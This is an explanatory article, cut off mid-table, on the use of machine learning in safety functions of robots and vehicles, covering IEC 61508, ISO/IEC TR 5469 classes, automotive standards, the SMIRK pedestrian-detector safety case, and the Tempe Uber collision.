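# AI in the safety functions of industrial machines and vehicles: uses, obstacles, and the validation of data and models

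## What is a safety function, and what changes when part of it is learned?

A safety function protects against a specific hazardous event by bringing a machine to a safe state or keeping it there. Examples are stopping a press when a hand crosses the beam of a light curtain, and closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with such functions when they depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. The standards for process plants, machinery and cars build on it.

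Engineers build most safety functions from sensors, relays and software that programmers write line by line. In machine learning, an algorithm instead sets the program's behaviour from examples. Much of the difficulty with learned software arises because the standards developed around software written by hand.

### A robot that has to stop

A mobile robot that carries parts through a factory hall where people also walk is subject to ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. The draft revision from ISO (2026) lists "autonomous mobile robot" among the machines it covers.

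The robot repeats four steps in a loop. A sensor, such as a laser scanner or camera, measures the space ahead. Software interprets the measurement as, for example, a person two metres away. A decision rule compares that distance with the distance the robot needs to stop. Then the actuators, in this case the brakes and drive motors, carry out the decision. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, lists the four steps as sense, understand, decide and act.

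The robot keeps moving during every step. Suppose it travels at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.3 seconds to sense, interpret and decide, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 0.45 metres before braking starts and another 1.13 metres before it stops, so it has to detect the person at least 1.6 metres away to stop in time.

The robot uses this loop both for ordinary control, such as driving to the shelf, where a failure makes the parts late, and for the safety function of stopping before it reaches a person. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from the German testing company, describes how the safety requirement has become stricter. Under the older European standard, EN 1525, person detection only had to produce a signal that let the brakes stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to actually stop before its rigid parts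 or load touch a stationary person, so an assessor has to judge the scanner, software and brakes as one chain. The standard doesn't cover a person who steps sideways into the truck's path, which is a considerable exception in a busy hall.

The two functions still affect each other. They can share a control system, and a route planner that sends the robot through crowded aisles triggers its protective stop more often. So it matters where in the machine AI is used, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 assigns different "usage levels" to AI inside a safety function and AI that only influences one indirectly.

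### Hazard, risk and safe state

Functional safety gives some everyday words a narrow meaning. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the heavy moving robot in the example. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, here the robot reaching a person without stopping. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Nobody can reduce risk to zero, so safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

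The safe state is a condition in which the hazard is under control. For the factory robot, that means standing still with the brakes on. Stopping is not safe for every machine, since an aircraft in flight has to keep flying.

How much risk does a safety function take away? Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, starts from the risk of the machine without the function and writes the reduction as a subtraction:

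actual reduction = greatest possible reduction − loss − corruption

The first term on the right is the risk reduction the function would achieve if it never failed. Loss is the part of that reduction that disappears when the function does not operate. Corruption is new risk from operating wrongly, as when the robot brakes hard when nobody is there and throws its load. Fowler complains that engineers in the transport sector spend far more effort on failures than on the first term. A camera that cannot pick out people in fog can remove little risk, however reliable its electronics. Such a shortfall, where nothing in the system is broken, is usually called a functional insufficiency.

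### How often may the function fail?

Failures fall into two classes. The first is random hardware failure, which comes from wear or chance in a component, as when a relay contact sticks or a brake spring cracks. *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, notes that no one can predict a single failure with certainty, but the failure rate may well be predictable. Engineers can then use that rate in their calculations, and they can fit a second relay in case the first one sticks.

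A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design or the process and recurs whenever the same conditions occur. If a programmer enters the stopping distance of an empty robot, the robot will overshoot on every run with a full load. Replacing the controller with an identical one won't help, because the error is in the design and has to be corrected there.

IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions that run continuously, or that the machine needs at least once a year, the standard sets a range of dangerous failures per hour for each level. Each range includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one.

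| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval in non-stop operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The intervals are long for a single machine but much shorter across a fleet. A hundred robots running round the clock, each at the weak end of SIL 2, would together have a little under one dangerous failure a year. Such a failure injures someone only if a person is in the robot's way.

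Other sectors have their own scales. Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026) explains that machine builders may choose between IEC 62061, which uses SIL, and ISO 13849, which uses performance levels (PL). Performance levels run from a to e, and both schemes are based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (ISO, 2010). ISO 3691-4 requires PL d, which covers the same probability range as SIL 2, for the robot's person detection and brake control. Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to D, based on the severity of the harm, how often the driving situation arises and how well the driver can control it. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), which set how rigorous the development process must be.

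A SIL is also more than a failure rate. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, points out that the calculated rates leave out some types of failure and give engineers little guidance on how to write software. Each level therefore also sets requirements for architecture, programming, tools and working practice. For decades, hardware has been assessed by its failure rate and software by the process used to develop it. The separation is even stricter in aviation. Quantitative safety targets there have applied only to hardware, according to Pai (2025) in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, while the software guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities and call for rigour in finding and correcting errors.

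### Where engineers want learning

Engineers want to use machine learning for four tasks in the robot's loop. Recognition means working out from sensor data what is in front of the machine, and learning is useful there because nobody can write rules for every posture, garment and half-hidden limb. Localisation means estimating where the machine is, and engineers hope learned methods will cope with halls where the landmarks move or look alike. Navigation means choosing a path and a speed, and a learned planner might anticipate how people walk instead of stopping for each of them. Control means turning the chosen movement into commands to motors and brakes, and learning is attractive where the effects of load, grip and wear are hard to model exactly.

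All these cases lack a good theory or a complete set of rules. Engineers most want to use learning in such cases, but the same lack makes its safety hard to demonstrate. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers can show that a model meets the safety requirements where a known scientific relationship connects inputs and outputs. Where the phenomena are too complex for that, the model may be neither transparent nor complete, which makes it hard to show that it meets the requirements.

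### How a model gets its behaviour

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The robot's person detector takes a camera image as input and outputs a statement such as "person, lower left" or "no person".

Developers first collect images, and people label them by marking where each person is. In training, an algorithm runs an image through the model and uses a formula, the loss function, to express the difference between the output and the label as a number. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce this number and repeats the process, often millions of times. The images used for training are called the training data.

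A low error on the training data is weak evidence that a model will work on new data. A model with enough parameters can fit the peculiarities of its examples, such as the orange vests that everyone happened to wear on the day of filming, and then do badly on anything else. To guard against this overfitting, developers hold back a tuning set, which they use to compare versions of the model, pick settings and decide when to stop training. But choosing the version that scores best on the tuning set fits the model to those images too, so the final evaluation needs a separate test set that played no part in development. ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats the independence of training and test data as something to enforce, through process management, tools or even separate teams.

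People in machine learning call the tuning step "validation", but in functional safety the word means the much larger task of showing that the finished system does what its safety requires. This causes confusion, because a model can pass validation in the machine learning sense before safety validation has begun.

Developers normally keep the parameters frozen while the model is in use. The model now receives images that nobody has labelled, and its expected error on such inputs is the generalisation error. Safety engineers want to know this figure, but Pai notes that nobody can calculate it exactly; theory can at best put a probabilistic bound on it.

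### The conditions of use

An expected error is meaningful only under stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Conventional standards already contain something similar. According to TÜV Rheinland, ISO 3691-4 assumes an average temperature of 25 °C in continuous duty, short peaks of 40 °C, at least 5 °C indoors and an altitude of 2,000 metres. Such a list covers much of what matters for brakes and batteries. A camera with a learned detector also needs limits on lighting, dust, reflections from wet floors, clothing, posture and how much of a person a stack of boxes may hide.

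Pai calls for supplementing the list of limits with a careful account of how often the various inputs occur within the domain. A hall where people walk upright and a repair bay where mechanics kneel all day may fall inside the same limits, yet the detector receives very different inputs in each.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those in its training or test data. It can result from poorly chosen data at the start or develop later as the seasons change, for example when low winter sun falls across the floor. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives another cause, a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. It also describes a related problem, concept drift, in which the correct output changes but the inputs look the same. If the operator speeds up a machine, a model that learned a safe distance at the old speed will keep giving a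 distance that is now too short.

### What changes

Programmers check conventional safety software against a written specification. Lundteigen traces the requirement "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure" through the stages. The design documents narrow it to one pressure transmitter (on a named rack, card and channel), a piece of shutdown logic, and one valve. A reviewer can ask which requirement any line of the program serves, and a line that serves none should not be there.

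The top requirement for a learned person detector is easy to write, since it must detect every person within a given distance. That requirement cannot be traced to more detailed ones, because no document describes what a person looks like. The selection of training data and the loss function replace the specification, and no separate part of the model's parameters handles kneeling people that a reviewer could inspect. A learned detector is also harder to repair. In conventional software, a programmer can usually correct one rule and retest what depends on it, whereas developers who add five thousand images of kneeling mechanics to the training data may find that the model has become worse at detecting people carrying ladders.

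Lundteigen recalls that many safety professionals raised similar objections when programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s. They distrusted the controllers because software was less transparent than relays and harder to verify, and could contain faults that went unnoticed for years. Industry responded with better development methods and, eventually, IEC 61508. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because engineers using the new methods could check those controllers' programs against a written specification.

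The second change is in the kind of errors that occur. A frozen model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. If the detector misses a person in an image, it will miss that person every time it receives the same image. This is a systematic failure by the definition above, but it looks random on the factory floor because nobody knows which image will come next.

A learned detector's failure rate depends on its surroundings as well as on the model. Suppose a robot's detector fails on only one kind of scene, a person kneeling in dark overalls against a dark pallet. If that scene makes up one encounter in 100,000 in a warehouse, the robot fails once in 100,000 encounters. If it makes up one encounter in 100 in a repair bay, the same robot with the same parameters fails a thousand times as often there. Pai defines a model's failure probability by weighting each wrong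 answer with the frequency of its input, but the figure holds only as long as those frequencies stay the same.

The detector therefore fits neither category of the old division. The methods for hardware assume that components fail independently. Two relays seldom stick in the same second, but two copies of one model given the same image will miss the same person. Checking the next camera frame helps little, because the scene barely changes in a few hundredths of a second. A periodic inspection would find a worn brake, but it would find the model unchanged since delivery. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to perform its function, and there is no such condition when the detector misses the mechanic.

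The methods for software do not fit learned components either. Conventional software can also contain errors that surface only on certain inputs, but it has never needed a quantitative target for them. Careful development aims at a correct program, and developers remove the errors that reviewers find. With a detector, a team can do everything right in training and still see in its own test results that the detector misses some share of people. Rigorous development alone does not ensure that this share is small enough. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a level of development rigour and a quantitative safety target for learned components, and adds that the available guidance does not yet explain how to derive a valid performance requirement for the component from such a target.

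## What do functional safety standards say about AI?

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before neural networks became the usual way to recognise objects in images. Its part on software has a single table row about artificial intelligence, and much of what engineers believe about AI in safety functions comes from that row.

### The 2010 edition of IEC 61508

The software part of IEC 61508 has tables that list techniques, with a rating for each SIL. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* explains the ratings. Developers who leave out a "highly recommended" technique must explain why, and they may replace a "recommended" one with something equivalent. A dash means there is no recommendation for or against the technique. "Not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, and developers who use it anyway should justify the choice.

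The table on software architecture lists AI in row 5, with a dash at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) gives the reasons from a companion table. AI may make it harder to obtain software that meets its specification, has no built-in design faults, and is understandable, predictable and testable.

Engineers often shorten this to a general rule. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, says the standard's key guidance is that AI is not recommended above SIL 1. But the row has a narrower title, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, which is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The rows around it list error-detecting codes, retry mechanisms, graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, which are all ways for software to cope with faults while it runs.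 *AI at work* (2021) also says the row is about error correction, and notes that another part of IEC 61508 calls AI a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. The committee seems to have been thinking of a program that repairs a control system, not a neural network that looks for people in camera images.

So the 2010 edition doesn't ban learned detectors, but it makes them very hard to justify because all the other rows still apply. An annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469 comments on each of those rows. Many measures carry over, such as interface testing, fault trees and configuration management. Measures that assume a person wrote the program are harder to apply. Structural coverage, for instance, requires tests to execute every branch of the code. A deep neural network has hardly any branches, so a handful of images can achieve full coverage and reveal almost nothing about which people the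 network will miss. The annex suggests replacing limits on module size with limits on nodes, connections or layers, but it proposes no numbers.

More encouragingly, it notes that the sensor standards IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1 already define person detection in measurable terms. For example, a certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. A builder can apply the same rule to a network. The rule doesn't describe what a person looks like, but testers can check whether the network meets it.

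*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a paper from the ExamAI project, considers whether the committee could write separate tables for each kind of AI, graded by SIL like the existing ones. The measures listed for SIL 3 would have to be as effective for a neural network as the traditional SIL 3 measures are for programmed software. The project doubted that AI could satisfy such claims in practice, since a SIL 4 function that acts only on demand may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

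*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument for railways, where functions such as interlocking on the Copenhagen Metro are at SIL 4. According to the paper, railways don't currently use AI in these functions because AI models are typically designed for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, which is too low to meet the tolerable hazard rates. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is measured per input and a hazard rate is measured in dangerous failures per hour. Still, if every demand depended on one answer from a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, the function would fail once in a hundred demands, which is a hundred times as often as SIL 4 allows.

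### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024. As a technical report, it contains information but no binding requirements. It describes an AI application by where the AI is used (the usage level) and how well existing methods can deal with the technology (the technology class).

The table below gives the usage levels. Most of the examples were added for the factory robot, but the one at level C follows the report's own example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act.

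| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network whose output stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses brake wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes the stopping logic |
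| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner that changes how often the robot must stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | A parcel-label reader in a software sandbox |

The boundaries between the lettered categories are less clear than they appear. A note in the report warns that a diagnostic function can be a minor aid or critical to safety, and that the evaluation may change accordingly. For example, A2 includes both a brake diagnosis that only adds a line to the maintenance log and one that engineers rely on to keep worn brakes out of service.

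The wording for the B levels is also hard to apply. On a natural reading, a programmer who has an AI assistant write the robot's stopping logic is working at B1, even though no AI runs on the finished robot and a reviewer can read and test the logic like any other code.

### Technology classes

Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which the standards are not enough and developers cannot identify such requirements and methods.

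A single component can contain elements of several classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. Reviewers can check the libraries systematically, so they belong to class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

Usage level and technology class together determine what a builder can do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
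|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Apply existing standards | Apply an "appropriate set of requirements" | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

The original table has a separate row for each level, but the class II entries from A1 to C are identical, so the table doesn't show how much more evidence a network that stops the robot needs than a planner that only affects the stop indirectly. A footnote leaves builders to work out each set of requirements from established risk-reduction concepts and the literature the report reviews.

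According to the report's table, there are no known properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough for class III outside level D.

The table's footnotes also restrict learning. At level D they allow it both during development and in operation, but from A1 to C they allow it only during development. That would exclude a person detector that adjusted its parameters while the robot was driving, because its behaviour would gradually move away from what the developers had tested. The main text is less strict. It calls for very careful consideration before such adaptive systems are used at levels A to C, but does not quite prohibit them.

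For class II, TR 5469 describes a procedure that divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human experts, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers name the properties they want, such as robustness. They then break each property down into topics, choose methods for each topic, and set criteria for accepting the results. They must also give an overall argument that connects these criteria to the machine's tolerable risk.

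Another annex comes closest to providing SIL-graded tables for AI. It sorts measures by low, middle and high requirements. For robustness, the low grade lists standard practice such as cross-validation. The middle grade adds adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to provoke errors. At the high grade, developers also evaluate the maximum safe radius, which is how far an input can change before the model's answer changes. The annex does not tie the three grades to SILs, so readers cannot tell from it which measures a SIL 2 function needs.

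### Three cases

The first example is a robot that brakes when the measured distance to an obstacle, in metres, falls below 0.4 plus 1.1 times its speed in metres per second. An engineer chose both numbers. At 1.5 metres per second, the rule gives 2.05 metres, more than the 1.6 metres the robot in the first section needed. The rule can stop the robot, so it is at level A1. It belongs to class I because TR 5469 counts simple linear functions as AI models and allows hand-set parameters to follow the ordinary safety life cycle.

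The rule could stay in class I even if an algorithm had found the two numbers from a thousand test stops, as long as engineers analysed and verified the result. The class therefore depends on whether people can understand and check the model.

A neural person detector that triggers the stop is also at A1. The closest precedent for its class is a mobile warehouse robot described in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. A neural network estimates the distance to each point in the robot's camera images. Ordinary software turns these estimates into a 3D view and checks for safety violations, and the robot stops if there is one. The text puts the network in class II.

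One could arguably claim the same class for a person detector, but the claim is harder to justify. Testers can measure the correct distance to a pallet with a ruler or a laser, but people have to decide what the correct answer is for a person detector, such as whether a leg behind a crate counts as a person.

The last case is a learned route planner on a robot that also has a conventional laser scanner with its own stop. The scanner will stop the robot whatever the planner does, but the planner's choice of route affects how often the stop has to act. TR 5469 puts AI that changes this demand rate at level C. A class II planner therefore needs the corresponding set of requirements, while the table has no adequate methods for a class III planner, even with the independent scanner.

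That result is severe, and builders will want to argue for level D instead. But the report's examples of separation at level D are a sandbox and a hypervisor, which isolate programs on one computer and don't keep the robot away from people in the aisle. A builder could also argue that the stop was designed for continuous use, so its calculated failure rate holds however often the planner triggers it. That argument would cover the electronics, but frequent braking still wears the brakes, and the scanner could miss someone at each extra encounter.

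### Who decides between class II and class III?

The class assigned to a network can decide whether a builder may use it at all, but TR 5469 does not specify who assigns it. In practice, the developer will propose a class and an independent assessor will accept or reject it, since IEC 61508 already requires an independent assessment.

The criterion for class II is loose. It must be "still possible" to identify additional requirements, methods and techniques. The warehouse robot example shows how easily this can be met. The report first lists the properties the robot's network must have, some of them as open questions, such as how many images are enough for training. It then analyses only one property, verifiability, and only for the output stage. The resulting criteria include "pixel level KPIs" (performance figures for single pixels), test plans and predetermined stopping criteria, but the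 report gives no values for any of them. It states that the same analysis applies to the other properties and concludes that the network is class II.

The automotive example, a camera network in a car, follows the same pattern. The report specifies the data set and the labelling in detail, including a third annotator for a random 10 per cent of the images, but it doesn't define diversity between networks or explain how to ensure enough of it.

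The definition of class II refers to methods that achieve *the necessary risk reduction*, which can be read as requiring the developer to show that the methods suffice for the particular function, SIL and site. On this reading, the same network might be class II at SIL 1 in a fenced aisle and class III at SIL 3 on a public road. TR 5469 gives this reading some support, since it notes that the methods' effectiveness differs between applications and usage levels. If listing methods is enough, almost any network is class II, because a developer can always list some.

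The stricter reading is the one that protects people, but under it nobody can know the class until most of the safety evidence is in, so developers can no longer use the class to rule out technologies early. The examples in the report follow the looser reading, and developers will probably copy them.

The border between classes II and III also moves over time. The report's statement about class III applies as of its publication date, so a new verification method could shift a technology from class III to class II without any change to the model.

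### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 includes these classes under the name "software technology classes". BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the page where Britain's standards body invited comments on Part 1, contains the draft scope. The draft applies to class I algorithms without further conditions, and to class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. This is a considerable change from the table row that advises against AI. The sentence that sets out this scope does not mention class III.

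The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear about which classes it covers. The BSI version states that the document applies to class I, then adds "software technology class II and III" after a semicolon, with no verb to show whether it applies to them too. If the sentence is read as a continuous list, the document covers class III, which contradicts Part 1. This looks like an editing error, but it is in the part that software developers will work from.

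The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's catalogue entry shows no result and still lists the edition as in development (IEC, 2026), so the 2010 edition remains the published one. IEC's summary of the changes mentions a "clarification" on artificial intelligence in the scope but does not quote it. National committees can only approve or reject a text at this stage, so they cannot add a rule on class III between the vote and publication.

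Voting on Part 7 of IEC 61508, the overview of techniques, closed on the same day. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. On its *Standards Development* page, the 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. Serbia's national standards institute lists the part with the examples as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026, so it is still some way from publication. The examples matter more than in most standards because, as long as the definition of class II is so loose, assessors will look to them to judge how much evidence is enough.

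### Does the learned function get a SIL?

A SIL belongs to a complete safety function, which for the robot includes everything from the camera to the brakes. Under the draft of Part 1, a builder may apply the standard to a component, but the component does not receive a final SIL of its own. A note in the BSI version allows the SIL concept for the *hardware* that executes class I, II or III algorithms.

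That note could easily mislead a buyer. Suppose a manufacturer develops a processor for use up to SIL 3, and a robot builder runs a person detector on it. The SIL 3 claim means that the processor very rarely corrupts the calculation. The detector can still miss a mechanic kneeling in front of a dark pallet, even when the processor makes no error.

The safety target still applies to the whole function, including the neural network. Under TR 5469, the required level of safety doesn't depend on whether a system uses AI, so the robot's protective stop needs PL d whether it uses a neural network or a laser scanner. For class II, the draft scope and TS 22440 together would in principle let an assessor grade the complete function. For class III, Part 1 provides a SIL only for the hardware, not for the software.

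IEC 61508 leaves a gap even for class II. It grades software by its systematic capability, the highest SIL for which the development methods are good enough. Good methods alone don't make a learned detector's misses rare enough, so someone also has to specify how often the detector may be wrong.

### Cars

Carmakers divide the work differently. They sort hazards by cause and have a separate standard for each kind.

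ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, including random hardware failures and errors in development. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, it was the only safety standard that allowed AI, because it didn't mention AI. This permission is weak because the standard still calls for requirements tracing and code coverage measurement, which suit a neural network no better than the tables of IEC 61508 do.

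ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. Developers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, then improve the system or restrict its use. They must also argue that few hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered, a much more open-ended task than finding a faulty part.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adapts both approaches to AI elements in road vehicles and adds clauses on data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for urgent subjects before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

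Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in fog. ISO 26262 covers the failure if a memory fault corrupted the network's parameters, while ISO 21448 covers it if the hardware worked but the network cannot recognise people in fog. With a learned component, the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. For example, if the labelling team carelessly skipped people in foggy images, that is a development error and arguably falls under ISO 26262, yet on the road it looks exactly like the insufficiency that ISO 21448 covers. ISO/PAS 8800 treats hardware failures, systematic errors and insufficient outputs of the AI element together, so developers can start fixing the network without first settling which category the failure belongs to.

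An advantage of the automotive split over the classes of TR 5469 is that nobody has to declare at the outset whether adequate methods exist. But the split postpones that question, and the developer still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Machinery and aviation

Machine builders have less guidance. *AI at work* notes that ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine risk assessment, refers to IEC 61508 for software. IEC (2021) aligned the definitions in IEC 62061, another machinery standard, with those in IEC 61508, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes IEC 62061 as equally rigid about AI. The software requirements in ISO 13849 are likewise set for written programs. In the United States, ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) offers guidance, including on how safety engineers and data scientists can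 understand each other when neither group knows the other's field. For a European robot builder, the revision of IEC 61508 probably matters more, because the machinery standards rely on it so heavily.

In aviation, the software guideline DO-178C has no clause against neural networks, but it calls for developers to trace code to requirements and test it accordingly, which keeps large learned models out in practice. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes the guideline as a ban on AI at high integrity levels, which is too strong.

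SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation's technical standards, are working on a joint document for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The European regulator EASA has published concept papers that grade AI by how much authority it takes over from people, in levels that run from assistance through human-machine teamwork to advanced automation. The usage levels in TR 5469 depend instead on the AI's position relative to the safety function. A system that only advises a pilot would be at EASA's lowest level even if the advice concerned an imminent collision. EASA and TR 5469 agree more closely on learning in operation, because EASA's 2024 concept paper covers only models that finish learning before they go into service.

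## Can a learned system recognise people and obstacles reliably enough?

A camera-based safety function has to turn a stream of images into one of two actions, braking or driving on. Whether the machine stops for a person depends on a neural network, a threshold that an engineer chose, software that follows objects from one image to the next, and the rule that triggers the brakes.

### From image to brakes

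*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents every step of such a chain for SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians on country roads. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle, but anyone can inspect its code, data and safety case.

The first step is pre-processing. The camera delivers each image as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of every pixel, and software converts this grid to the size and range of values used in the network's training. SMIRK's simulated camera supplies ten images a second, each 752 by 480 pixels.

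The next step is detection, for which SMIRK uses a small version of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, with about 7.5 million parameters. The network divides the image into cells and, for each cell, predicts rectangles that might contain a person, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several rectangles usually land on the same person, so the software removes the duplicates. The score is not necessarily the probability that a rectangle contains a person. Far fewer than 90% of the rectangles that score 0.9 may contain one, and developers can find the actual share only by counting how many do.

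The software then compares the score with a threshold. In SMIRK, a rectangle counts as a pedestrian from 0.448 upwards.

Tracking links detections of the same object across successive images. This lets the machine estimate where a person is heading, and it can keep following them through an image in which the detector misses them. SMIRK leaves tracking to a radar. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK is meant for, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds.

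In SMIRK's last step, if the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules discard absurd results such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes, at full force, only if the detection passes both checks. The camera can therefore prevent braking but can't start it alone.

### Where to set the threshold

With a higher threshold, the machine ignores more doubtful rectangles, including some that contain people. In the invented example below, a detector examines 1,000 images with a person and 1,000 without.

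| Threshold | People missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 110 | 1 |

With any detector, a higher threshold can only add misses and remove false detections. Reducing both takes a better detector or a better image.

The right threshold depends on the machine. On a slow factory robot, a false stop loses only a few seconds and no driver can step in after a miss, so the builder would choose a low threshold. But if the robot keeps stopping for shadows, staff will look for ways to switch the function off. SMIRK's developers made the opposite choice, judging that a driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian but cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. Within 50 metres, they therefore allowed the detector to miss pedestrians in up to 7 per cent of images but to produce false detections in only 0.1 per cent. These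 limits would not suit the robot because they rely on a driver being able to brake.

A threshold also depends on the data used to set it. Borg and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.448 because it gave 0.1 per cent false detections on their tuning set, but the rate on the final test set was 0.21 per cent. The only decoy shape in the development data was a cylinder, while the final test set had cubes and pyramids.

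The second network, the anomaly filter, cut false detections from 0.21 to 0.015 per cent but raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent.

Nearly all the extra misses involved a male construction worker, one of three figures in the final test set. The others are a woman in business clothes and a child. Borg and colleagues report results separately for men, women and children, so the results for men cover the construction worker alone. The filter added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were failures to detect him. All three figures move through the same scenarios, so each accounts for about a third of the close-range images. His miss rate within 50 metres is therefore roughly 9 per cent, above the 7 per cent limit, which SMIRK meets only as an average. The filter worked as designed, because it rejects images unlike the training data, which contained nobody in work clothes.

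### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues prepared a safety case for the pedestrian detector using AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. They claim that the detector meets its safety requirements within a deliberately tiny domain. The domain is a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the argument fills 34 documents and data sets. Engineers who had no part in training the model ran the final tests.

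| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector with the filter meets all requirements, but the last row is doubtful. The written requirement allows at most 1 per cent of sequences to have more than one miss. The measured figure is 2.3 per cent, which passes only because the results apply a limit of 3 per cent.

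The same row shows that the next camera image helps little after a miss. If the detector's misses were independent from one image to the next, about 0.002 per cent of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. The measured rate for the detector alone is about seventy times higher.

In 25 complete driving scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK detected the person at the first opportunity and braked every time. Two of these scenarios still ended in a collision, because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the moving car. SMIRK did not brake for any of the decoy shapes.

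SMIRK is good evidence that a team can write a complete and checkable argument for a learned detector, but much weaker evidence that such a detector is safe enough. The developers took the 93 per cent figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that SMIRK could reach it, rather than deriving it from a tolerable risk. The test for partly visible people included only those cut off by the edge of the image, of whom the detector found 84 per cent, or 78 per cent with the filter. It did not include people partly hidden behind objects, such as a stack of boxes.

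### Tracking and the Tempe collision

A machine can fail to stop even when its detector picks up a person in time. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
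|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
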